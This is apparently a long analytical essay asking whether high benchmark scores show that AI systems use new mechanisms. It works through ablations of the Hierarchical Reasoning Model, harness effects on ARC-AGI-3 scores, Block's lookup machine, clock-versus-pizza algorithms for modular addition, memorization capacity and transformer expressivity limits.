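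The outer loop mattered much more. Allowing one refinement added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. ARC Prize also varied the number of passes separately in training and testing. A model trained with up to 16 passes but tested with only one scored over 15 points higher than a model trained and tested with one. Most of the benefit therefore came from how the loop changed the weights during training, so removing the loop only at test time would have led to a serious underestimate of its effect.

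HRM's score also depended on its training data. Most systems receive a task's example pairs when they answer, but HRM receives only the new input grid and an identification number for the task, so it has to learn during training which rule belongs to which number. The developers therefore trained it on 560 other tasks and on the example pairs, but not the test answers, from the 400 tasks they would test it on. When ARC Prize removed the other 560 tasks from the training data, HRM still scored 31%. Most of its score came from training on the test tasks' example pairs, and a smaller part came from rules it had learned from other tasks.

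Even the 31% may be partly due to training on some tasks improving results on others, since the model trained on all 400 together. ARC Prize did not have time to train a separate model on each task, but guessed that doing so would score close to 21%, the result of an earlier method that works that way.

HRM is also larger than the usual figure of 27 million weights suggests, because it keeps what it has learned about each puzzle's identification number in a separate table. *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) gives 27.3 million weights for the network and another 448.7 million for the table, so the network holds only about 6% of the system's weights. The transformer in ARC Prize's comparison used the same kind of table, so the comparison was still fair.

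#### Later studies of the hierarchy

Other groups reached similar conclusions about the two modules. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed the H module and gave its layers to the L module. The simpler model did as well as the original or slightly better, and ran in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) compared one shared module with two separate ones at the same number of weights. The shared module did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, separate modules did slightly better on Sudoku and one other task, and the two designs were almost equal on arithmetic.

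Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, compared HRM with four other networks on very hard Sudoku puzzles. The networks that repeatedly refined their answer improved over 16 steps, while the other two hardly improved. A repeating transformer without a hierarchy solved slightly more puzzles than HRM. This agrees well with ARC Prize's results on a different kind of task.

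Researchers disagree more about what HRM does as it repeats its computation. Rodrigues and Kang call it iterative refinement. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, call it guessing. They found that on a single Sudoku the number of errors typically stays level for many steps and then drops to zero almost at once. HRM, which had trained only on hard puzzles, could solve extremely hard ones but fail on one with a single empty cell. It sometimes kept changing an answer that was already correct.

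Part of this disagreement may come from averaging. Ren and Liu also plotted the average error over many puzzles, and that curve falls smoothly because the jump happens at different steps for different puzzles. Rodrigues and Kang's curves are also averages, so they cannot show whether HRM improves an individual answer gradually.

The names of the modules are a poor guide to what they do. When Rodrigues and Kang changed the internal states, they found that H carried the developing solution to a Sudoku, but L carried more of the unfinished path in mazes. Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, disturbed the states at single positions in the grid. Within a cycle, disturbances in H spread no farther than disturbances in L, although one might expect a planner to have wider effects.

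HRM's score was real, but the hierarchy contributed little to it. The largest contributions came from repeated refinement, which earlier networks had already used, and from training on the test tasks' own examples. Both (3) and (4) look false for HRM at the level of architecture.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

The most widely quoted result for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 was 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, compared with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two models had run in different harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% in the harness that gave Sol 7.8%. TNW's own launch coverage had also compared the 99.9% with the 7.8%.

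ARC Prize ran both of Astra's tests. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model selects which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. When the conversation gets too long, this harness replaces earlier material with a shorter summary (compaction).

OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness threw away Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about one-sixth as much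 output.

ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. The last column is the difference between the two scores at each level.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
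| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Astra scored 36 to 81 points higher in the Provider Adapter than in the Standard harness, depending on the reasoning effort setting. Effort greatly affected the score in the Standard harness but hardly changed it in the Provider Adapter. Some of that contrast is unavoidable, because a system that already scores 97% has little room to improve. Still, Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter beat Astra with maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points.

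The Provider Adapter's advantage does not come from more computation. Across the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens in the Provider Adapter than in the Standard harness. Its best run cost about $19,000 in the Provider Adapter and $26,000 in the Standard harness.

It is less clear which feature of the Provider Adapter made the difference, because neither ARC Prize nor OpenAI has published separate scores for retained reasoning and compaction. Retained reasoning is the obvious candidate, but the gap was still 61.5 points with effort set to "none", when there should be little reasoning to retain. Compaction may account for much of that gap, or the setting may not switch reasoning off completely.

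#### Is memory part of the model?

Whether premise (2) is true of the 99.9% depends partly on which parts of the system count as the model and which as the harness. OpenAI argues that its models learn to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and that ChatGPT normally preserves it. On this view, that reasoning belongs to the model, and the Standard harness removes it. A person who forgot every thought after each move would also play badly. ARC Prize thinks that a future general intelligence should manage with its own notes, and that a common interface allows fairer comparisons between companies.

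Both arguments are reasonable, and they support different uses of the scores. The Provider Adapter score shows what people can get from Astra in a setting that suits it. The Standard harness is better for testing whether Astra itself improved on Sol, and the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% shows that it did. The rise does not show whether OpenAI changed the model's training, size or architecture.

Astra beat the human baseline mainly with the Provider Adapter, where it usually took fewer actions than the median person who finished the game. With the Standard harness, its total score was below that baseline. That score may still have been higher than the average tester's, which OpenAI estimates at 48% on the public games, but Astra played a different set of games.

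A harness can also greatly raise the score of another company's model. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, then cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. Someone who saw only the second result might conclude that Anthropic had made a breakthrough, even though the model was the same.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a maze solver, programs to handle combat and moving patrols, and a program to check its predictions against the game. If a program like the maze solver chooses the route, part of the mechanism behind the score is ordinary, readable code. The model achieved something by writing that code, but this is different from finding the route inside the network.

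#### What Astra's notes show

ARC Prize was struck by the notes Astra wrote during the games, which it described as compact symbolic world models. A world model is an internal model that can be used to predict the effects of actions. Astra recorded the positions of controls and the lengths of moving parts in a shorthand it made up. In one note, it planned to extend one part, retract another and then shorten the first.

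The notes are good evidence that Astra had worked out some of the rules and put them in a form it could use again. In the Standard harness, they are also one of the few ways an early discovery can influence a later move. But they don't show how Astra made the discovery, or which notes it relied on when it chose a move. Researchers could test whether it relied on a note by changing a coordinate in that note and watching what Astra does next, but ARC Prize reports no such test.

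The record is least complete for the best scores, because ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that passes from one request to the next in the Provider Adapter. OpenAI describes its models' private reasoning as messages, so publishing them would reveal more of what Astra wrote, but not the activity inside the network. ARC Prize had seen notes like Astra's from other models, though Astra's were more precise, so the notes are weak evidence that Astra has a mechanism earlier systems lacked.

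### Why a single ablation can mislead

The basic method is to change one component, keep everything else the same and compare the scores. The amount of computation must also stay the same, because more computation can raise a score without any change in design. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) describes a small network that solved 91.2% of very hard Sudoku puzzles with the usual number of passes, and 96.7% with four times as many passes at test time. If one design scores five points higher than another but uses much more computation, the computation may explain the difference.

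Components are harder to assess when the value of one depends on the others. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a simpler successor to HRM, uses a single small network but still keeps two internal states, one for working and one for the answer. Its developer found that merging the two states lowered its Sudoku score from 87.4% to 71.9%. This suggested that the model needed two states.

Glass and colleagues found another way to remove the second state. After each pass, every number in their single state becomes a mixture of its old value and the network's new output. Some numbers switch to the new output immediately, while the slowest keep 48/49 of their old value. The model reads its answer only from the slower half. Without this averaging, the single-state model solved over 99% of its training puzzles but scored only 55.0%. With averaging, it scored 91.2% with the same number of weights and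 amount of computation as TRM. In the same experiments, TRM scored 88.3% at its best point in training and 77.3% at the end.

Glass and colleagues think that TRM's answer state helped by changing slowly, which made it harder for the network to memorize the training puzzles. If so, the earlier ablation was accurate but easy to misread, because TRM did depend on its second state but another component could do the same job.

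Ren and Liu's attempts to improve HRM show how large these interactions can be. The original model solved 54.5% of the Sudoku puzzles. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training data raised this by 5.4 points, and taking a vote among ten versions of the model, saved at different times during training, raised it by 10.2 points. Both changes together raised it by 28.4 points, well above the 15.6 points from adding the separate gains. Because the gain from each change depends on whether the other is present, a fair test has to include the model with neither change, with each one alone, and with both. For its two settings on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI published only the results with neither and with both.

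Researchers usually can't divide a score into shares that add up to the total, because the parts of a system depend on each other. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) tested a public version of TRM that scored 40% by voting over 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle. It scored 29.25% without the vote, and zero with the vote but the wrong puzzle number. The two losses add up to more than the original score because the vote only helps when the model is given the right puzzle number.

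They also looked at the answers after each round of repetition. The finished model scored 38.25% after the first round and 40.5% after the fourth, so the later rounds added little. ARC Prize's experiments on HRM suggest that repetition can still be important because most of its benefit can come during training. Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that the puzzle number acts as a key that retrieves a stored procedure for each task, but they inferred this from the model's behavior and did not check it inside the network.

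## How different mechanisms can give the same answers

Premise (3) is that no familiar mechanism could have produced the score. The strongest objection is that very different mechanisms can give the same answers, so the answers alone do not show which one a system uses.

### Block's machine

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. *Beyond Behavior* (Konigsberg, 2026) argues that modern benchmarks inherited Turing's assumption that good outputs are sufficient evidence of intelligence. Early researchers made modest claims from such evidence. IBM's team, for example, described Deep Blue in terms of search depth and hardware. According to Konigsberg, researchers made larger claims from the same kind of evidence once language models could take tests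 in every subject.

Turing allowed that a machine might do something very different from what a person does, and thought this need not matter if it played the imitation game well. The four-step argument relies on behaviour, the same kind of evidence Turing used, to reach a conclusion about mechanism, which he did not try to infer.

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass Turing's test without doing anything we would call thinking. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Suppose that programmers have listed all those in which one party's replies are sensible. When the judge types a message, the machine finds a listed conversation that starts with it and copies out the next line. After each later message, it finds a conversation that starts with everything typed so far and does the same. Its replies are as sensible as the programmers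 could make them, but it produces them only by searching a list.

Block was arguing against the idea that intelligence is just a matter of behaving intelligently, but his machine also shows that different kinds of processing can produce the same behaviour. Similarly, a table of the right answers would score 100% on any benchmark with a fixed set of questions. A lookup table is a familiar mechanism, so if "could" in premise (3) means only that something is logically possible, the premise is false of every such benchmark.

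A real network could not hold a table of every sensible conversation, so a defender can reply that premise (3) was only about realistic mechanisms. But small tables are realistic. Gemini 3 Flash recited a programming problem and its answer, so it had stored at least one entry.

Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin (2023) argue in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* that even if a network that works like the brain will behave like a person, a network that behaves like a person doesn't necessarily work like the brain. Similarly, a system may get the score that a particular mechanism would produce without using that mechanism. To infer the mechanism from the score, we would also need to know that nothing else produces that score.

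Premise (3) is meant to supply that knowledge, at least for familiar mechanisms, so only someone who skips it commits this fallacy. Guest and Martin's point shows how much of the argument depends on premise (3), but not that the premise is false.

### Matching Centaur without its training

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* tests this kind of inference on a real system. Centaur is a version of the language model Llama 3.1, further trained on more than ten million choices people made in psychology experiments. It predicts people's choices well, and its developers consider it a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. They too infer a mechanism from behaviour, though they claim the mechanism is humanlike rather than new.

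The LAPITHS paper concentrates on an experiment called the two-step task. A player first chooses one of two rockets, each of which flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. The player then chooses one of two aliens on that planet, who may or may not give the player treasure. Each alien's chance of giving treasure changes slowly over the game.

The researchers gave information about the rewards to five general-purpose language models that had not been trained on the psychology data, then measured how much probability each model gave to the choices people made. The score is the average negative logarithm of that probability, so lower is better, and a coin toss scores 0.69. Centaur had scored 0.51, and a standard psychological model of the task had scored 0.61. The best of the five, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 0.54. These scores mean that Centaur typically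 gave a probability of about 60% to the choice the person made, and Maverick about 58%.

This comparison has several problems. The five models could see which aliens would pay out on the current turn, but the human players had to choose before they found out. When the researchers removed that information, Maverick's score rose to 0.669 and GPT-5.1's to 0.688, close to what a coin toss would score. The researchers also had to estimate the five models' probabilities by asking for each choice 150 times, while Centaur's developers could read its probabilities directly.

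The comparison systems, which the paper calls "non-cognitive", are large language models like Centaur, so they might share much of its mechanism. Whether that mechanism counts as cognitive is part of the dispute. The experiment does show that a system given a list of payoffs, which no human player had, can come close to Centaur's fit.

Centaur's developers had also used its internal activity to predict brain scans of people playing the game. The LAPITHS researchers simply asked language models to write down activity levels for 14 brain regions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers correlated with the human scans at 0.93 on average. But the instructions included an example set of activity levels, and if some regions are always more active than others, a model could get a high correlation by repeating the example. The paper acknowledges that this may explain part of the result. The result is good evidence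 that a correlation across brain regions can be high without a brainlike mechanism in the model. It can't be compared with Centaur's result, which came from a different procedure.

The other part of LAPITHS compares a system with what psychologists think people do. For the two-step task, its checklist has four items: updating estimates after each reward, using the rockets' probabilities to plan the first choice, remembering information between steps, and having a limited memory. Centaur gets credit only for remembering. Such a comparison is better evidence than a score, but the paper gives Centaur no credit for planning because of Centaur's general design, without searching the network for a representation of the rockets' probabilities. A network can contain a representation that nobody designed into it, as researchers found when they looked for one of the board in Othello-GPT.

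### Two ways to add around a clock

Modular addition is a cleaner example. It works like a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock because the numbers start again after 12. This is addition modulo 12, and other numbers can take the place of 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59 and found that networks with perfect accuracy used different algorithms.

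Many of these networks represented each number as a point on a circle, like the hours on a clock. The number *a* sits at the angle *wa*, where *w* is 2π*k*/*p* and *k* is a whole number learned in training. For two inputs *a* and *b*, the network gives every possible answer *c* a raw score, called a logit, and outputs the *c* with the highest logit.

The "clock" algorithm adds the two angles. It does this by multiplying the coordinates of the two points, using the identity cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) and a similar one for the sine. It then compares the resulting angle with the angle for each possible answer, so the logit for *c* is proportional to

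cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The "pizza" algorithm never adds the angles. It finds the midpoint between the two points, which lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can work out the sum from the line. The lines divide the circle into slices, hence the name. Since a midpoint may be on either side of the centre, the network uses absolute values to ignore which side it is on. Its logit is approximately proportional to

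|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre.

Take *p* = 7 and *k* = 1. Both 5 + 6 and 0 + 4 equal 4 modulo 7, since 11 is 4 more than 7. The extra factor is |cos(π/7)| = 0.90 for 5 + 6 and |cos(4π/7)| = 0.22 for 0 + 4. The formulas give these logits:

| Possible answer *c* | Clock, either sum | Pizza, 5 + 6 | Pizza, 0 + 4 |
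|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| 2 or 6 | −0.22 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| 0 or 1 | −0.90 | −0.81 | −0.20 |

Both algorithms choose 4 each time. They also agree on every other sum modulo 7, because the extra factor does not depend on *c*. It multiplies all the logits for a given sum by the same positive number, which leaves their order unchanged. The factor would be zero only if the two inputs were opposite each other on the circle, as 1 and 7 are on a 12-hour clock, which cannot happen when *p* is odd.

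But the pizza is less robust. For 0 + 4, the right answer scores only 0.08 higher than the next best, compared with 0.38 for the clock, so a small error in the logits could change the pizza's answer. Real networks compensate by using several circles with different values of *k*, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

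#### Measurements that separate them

A test that records only the chosen answer cannot distinguish these two algorithms, but measurements of the network can. Zhong and colleagues slightly changed the internal point for *a*, then the one for *b*, and compared the effects on a logit. The pizza uses only the midpoint, to which both points contribute equally, so the two effects are identical and their similarity is 1. In the clock, each point's effect depends on where the other one is, and the similarity works out to cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)), which is 0.62 for 5 + 6 and −0.90 for 0 + 4.

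In the trained networks, the average similarity was 0.99 for a typical pizza and 0.33 for a typical clock. An ideal clock would average zero over all pairs, so the trained clock matched its formula only roughly. The pizza matched its formula more closely. When only one circle was left in the pizza network, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its logits, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

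A second measurement uses only the logits. In the table, the logit for the right answer is 1.00 for both sums in the clock, but in the pizza it falls from 0.90 to 0.22 as the inputs get farther apart. The trained networks showed the same contrast. Whether two systems give the same output can therefore depend on how much of the output a researcher records, and most benchmarks record only the final answer.

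Which algorithm a network learned depended partly on its architecture. Attention makes it easy to multiply two inputs together, which the clock requires. Networks with normal attention tended to learn the clock, while those with attention fixed at a constant learned the pizza, with a fairly sharp switch in between. Accuracy was 100% on both sides of the switch, so nobody could have discovered this difference from the scores.

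Some networks learned algorithms other than the clock and the pizza. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles. Others arranged them in lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain most of those algorithms.

Researchers had described the clock before, but the pizza was new to science in 2023. In that sense conclusion (4) is true of the pizza networks, but no one could have inferred this from their scores, because networks using the clock scored just as well. This is a reason not to look for new mechanisms only in systems with record scores.

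How different the two algorithms are depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 15 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, it must be 8. Similarly, each group of neurons in the networks gives high scores to a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and only the right answer scores highly with every group. At this level of description, clocks and pizzas share a mechanism, although their steps differ. Looking inside a network can therefore support more than one account of what it does, so anyone who calls a mechanism "new" should specify the level of description.

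### One picture from two networks

The two kinds of network in the addition example carry out different steps. Networks can also differ in how they organize what they have learned, even when they have the same layers. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. The picture is therefore a complete record of the network's behaviour, which researchers can never get for a language model.

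The first network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing their favourites from 15 at a time. The site then made small random changes to the networks behind the chosen pictures to produce the next 15. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then gave a second network the same layers, but with random weights, and trained it in the usual way to reproduce the skull. The two networks' pictures look identical.

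Every neuron responds to every pixel, so its activity can also be drawn as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and different neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. The layers of the trained copy show an irregular patchwork, and symmetry appears only at the output. Changing one weight in the bred network could make the mouth taller or the skull wink, while changing one in the copy distorted the picture with no clear pattern.

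Kumar and colleagues call the copy's organization fractured, because it handles the two sides of the skull separately instead of using one rule for both, and entangled, because changing one feature disturbs others. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the difference in causal terms: two representations can match in everything an observer sees but respond differently when someone intervenes on them.

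For premise (3), the comparison is strong evidence that knowing a network's architecture and all its answers is not always enough to show how its knowledge is organized. It is much weaker evidence about large models, because Kumar and colleagues studied a few small networks and extended the idea to language models largely by analogy. In one of their examples, GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong all three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. This is a tiny sample from an old model, and because the answers differed, it cannot show that a model can give good answers while its knowledge is disorganized.

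### When a rival explanation is good enough to matter

A defender of the inference can reply that scientists routinely infer hidden causes by choosing the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence, a method philosophers call inference to the best explanation. If the possibility of another explanation were enough to stop them, they could never conclude anything.

Konigsberg describes a well-known 1971 experiment in which Shepard and Metzler asked people whether two drawings showed the same object turned to a different angle. Response times rose steadily with the angle, by about one second for every 60 degrees. Shepard and Metzler inferred that people rotate the object in their minds. The participants could in principle have had a mental table that listed an answer and a delay for every pair of drawings. Nobody rejects the inference on that basis, because there is no reason to believe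 in such a table, and it would not explain why the delays increased with the angle.

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions that a sceptical explanation has to meet. It must compete with the original explanation, so that accepting it means rejecting the original, and it must be the better explanation. The paper is about whether language models have mental states, but the same conditions apply here.

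Many common sceptical remarks fail the first condition. A network can carry out a sophisticated algorithm by multiplying matrices, as the clock and pizza networks do, so "It is only multiplying matrices" is true of a language model but doesn't rule out such an algorithm. "It only predicts the next token" has the same problem, because predicting the next token after "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task.

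These remarks also do badly on the second condition. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that simplicity settles the matter only when two explanations are otherwise equally good, so the sceptic can't defend the remarks just by saying that they are simpler because they assume less. An explanation that fits any output cannot predict which tasks a model will fail. The hypothesis that a model can keep track of other people's beliefs does better, since it predicts success on new tasks that require this.

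More specific sceptical explanations can pass both tests. If a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, the best explanation may be that the tutor reuses questions. But a single failure may reflect a problem with performance rather than a lack of competence. Language models used to miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry", which Grzankowski and colleagues attribute to the models receiving tokens rather than letters.

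This reply removes Block's machine as a reason to doubt any particular claim about a real network. It does much less to support premise (3), because the other rivals in this section come from experiments on real networks. Clocks and pizzas both appeared in networks trained on the same problems, and an ordinary transformer nearly matched the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. When a realistic rival predicts the same score, the score is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

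Suppose that before a test we think a familiar mechanism is ten times as likely as a new one. If both would produce the high score equally often, the odds are still ten to one after we see it. If the new mechanism would produce it four times as often, the odds fall to ten to four, and the familiar mechanism is still more likely. Premise (3) is in effect the claim that a familiar mechanism would never produce the score. Supporting that claim requires examining the familiar mechanisms and showing that they would not produce it.

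Conclusion (4) also does poorly by the standard that Grzankowski and colleagues apply to sceptics. "A new mechanism did it" would fit any high score and predicts nothing about the next test. It becomes a serious explanation only when someone describes the mechanism and works out what else should be true. The pizza hypothesis, for example, predicted weak logits for numbers on opposite sides of the circle and equal effects from the two inputs, and measurements confirmed both.

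The sceptic's case shows that a score cannot establish premise (3) by itself, but not that the premise is false of any particular system. To show that it is false, a sceptic has to name a familiar mechanism and demonstrate that this mechanism can reach the score under the same conditions.

Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that it can be reasonable to attribute fairly undemanding mental states, such as beliefs and knowledge, to language models. But if a network can know that 5 + 6 is 4 modulo 7, then a network that uses the Clock algorithm and one that uses the Pizza algorithm both know it, even though they compute the answer differently.

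## What performance alone can establish about internals

Answers alone rarely identify a mechanism, but they can sometimes rule one out. For example, a network may be too small to store a table of answers, or a calculation may need more consecutive steps than the network can take. An agent may also achieve so many different goals that researchers can work out from its choices how its environment works. These are the strongest arguments for inferring something about a system's internals from its performance, but they also depend on facts that a score leaves out, such as the network's size or how researchers picked the questions.

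### A table too large to store

Suppose a language model with no calculator adds ten-digit numbers. A researcher picks 300 of the roughly 10²⁰ possible pairs at random, and the model adds all 300 correctly. If the model got 1% of all sums wrong, its chance of passing this test would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The researcher can therefore be 95% confident that the model's error rate across all possible pairs is below about 1%.

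A model that looked up its answers would need to store nearly the whole table of sums to do this well. The sum of two ten-digit numbers is one of about 20 billion possibilities, so each entry takes about 34 bits, and the whole table, with about 10²⁰ entries, takes about 3.4 × 10²¹ bits.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a network can store. They trained small transformers on random sequences, which contain no pattern, so a model can predict them only by storing them. They calculated how many fewer bits it took to describe the training data with the trained model than without it. As they added data, this saving grew until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (parameters are a network's adjustable numbers, mostly its weights). Using 32 bits instead of 16 for each parameter raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83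 bits.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could store about 10¹¹ of the answers, or one in a billion, so it would almost never have the answer to a randomly chosen sum. Block's machine is impossible to build for the same reason.

The trillion-parameter model's exact capacity is uncertain. The networks that learned random sequences were far smaller, with fewer than seven million parameters. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter for another group of transformers. According to the paper, such figures measure how much a network stored during training, which may be less than it could hold. But a parameter written in 16 bits cannot hold more than 16 bits. Even at that limit, the trillion-parameter model could store only about one answer in 200 million.

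So the model must use some pattern that the answers share. Morris and colleagues build this distinction into their definition of memorization. Let *x* be a training example, θ a reference model that has learned the general pattern in the data, and θ̂ the trained network. The information that the network has memorized about *x* is

H(*x* | θ) − H(*x* | θ, θ̂),

where H is the length of the shortest description of *x* for someone who already has whatever stands after the bar. If *x* is a sum and θ can add, the answer needs no further description, so the network has nothing to memorize about it. A network trained on a text that gives the 31-digit value of 2¹⁰⁰ may later repeat this value because it stored the digits or because it can do the multiplication. The output alone does not show which.

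#### What the argument leaves open

The counting argument rules out only the storage of whole answers. The addition method children learn at school also uses a table of the 100 sums of two single digits, and combines its entries by carrying. A network could do the same, or use something like the clock or pizza algorithm, or a method nobody has described.

The model could even use a method that is wrong. For example, it might add column by column but lose any carry that has to pass through three or more consecutive columns that each add up to nine. In 4,995 + 5,006, the carry from the units has to pass through the tens, hundreds and thousands, so this method gives 1 instead of 10,001. Only about 0.3% of random ten-digit sums contain such a carry, so the method has about a 39% chance of getting 300 out of 300. The researcher's claim that the error rate is below 1% would be correct, even though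 the model's method of addition was faulty. A test with 3,000 random sums would almost certainly reveal the fault.

#### When a stored table is small enough

Most benchmarks do not meet the argument's conditions. The argument requires far more possible questions than the network can store, but a test on pairs of single digits has only 100. The answer key for a multiple-choice test with 10,000 questions and four options is 20,000 bits, which about 5,600 parameters could hold at the measured rate. Recognizing each question takes more storage, but still very little for a model with billions of parameters.

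The questions must also be new to the model. If the researcher publishes her 300 sums and a developer trains the model on them, the table needs only 300 entries instead of 10²⁰, and fewer than 3,000 parameters could hold the answers.

Finally, the researcher has to draw the questions at random from the whole set. If she makes them up herself, she may favour round numbers or easy carries, and the 1% bound then applies only to the kind of sum she tends to make up. Random drawing is easy for arithmetic, where a computer can pick the digits. It is much harder for a history exam, because nobody has a list of all possible history questions.

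A model's limited capacity does not rule out contamination either. Morris and colleagues mention a model with eight billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store less than 4 gigabytes, so it cannot have memorized most of that text. In their own experiments on text, models memorized individual examples until they reached capacity and then relied more on general patterns. But a benchmark can take up a tiny part of 4 gigabytes, and benchmark questions often appear on many websites, which gives a model several chances to learn them.

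### More steps than one pass allows

The obvious way to work out how a list of instructions rearranges five cups in a row is to follow the instructions one at a time. A transformer that answers immediately may not be able to do this, because it makes only one pass through a fixed number of layers. A longer list gives it more positions to process in parallel, but no more layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, turned this observation into a theorem by comparing transformers with circuits of simple gates. The most powerful of these gates are threshold gates, which turn on when at least a given number of their inputs are on. A circuit's depth is the largest number of gates on any path from input to output. Suppose the input has *n* tokens and the precision of the transformer's numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of *n*. Then a circuit can reproduce one pass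 of the transformer with a depth that doesn't depend on *n* and a number of gates that grows only polynomially, for instance as *n*² or *n*³.

Computer scientists call the class of problems such circuits can solve TC⁰. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) proves similar results for precision far beyond what is practical, so higher precision does not avoid the limit. Problems that probably lie outside TC⁰ include solving systems of linear equations exactly and deciding whether a sentence fits an arbitrary grammar. If they do, a transformer that answers in one pass will fail on some sufficiently large examples of them, whatever its training.

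#### How written steps help

A chain of thought largely removes this limit. In the cup example, the model can write down the order after each instruction, so each pass only has to apply one instruction to the last order written.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the limit depends on the number of written steps:

| Written steps for an input of length *n* | What a transformer can compute |
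|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log *n* | At most the problems a computer can solve with memory proportional to log *n* |
| Proportional to *n* | The result of any finite-state machine, which includes the cups |
| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine has a fixed set of states and changes state with each new input, as the row of cups does. The last two rows assume an idealized form of attention and a slight change to how the network rescales its numbers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) summarizes proofs that a transformer with no limit on the number of steps can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The proofs use the written tokens to record the machine's state and memory.

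*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested the limit with a problem equivalent to the cups, restricted to rearrangements that amount to an even number of swaps, which leaves 60 possible final orders. Small transformers trained to write each intermediate result were right every time, for lists of up to 128 instructions. When meaningless filler replaced the written results, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing one of the 60 orders. The filler gave the network more positions to process but no useful intermediate results.

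They also trained networks to answer without writing anything. In a single pass, a network with two layers kept track of about the first 8 instructions, one with four layers about 30, and one with eight layers about 110. All of them failed once the lists got long enough.

#### What success without written steps would show

Suppose a model solved the cup problem for lists of every length without writing anything down. If the problem lies outside TC⁰, the model could not be an ordinary transformer making a single pass. It would need more steps, perhaps from a loop like the one in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model or from a program in its harness. This is the closest that performance comes to proving something about architecture, and it excludes only one. The explanation could still be familiar, since networks with loops are older than transformers.

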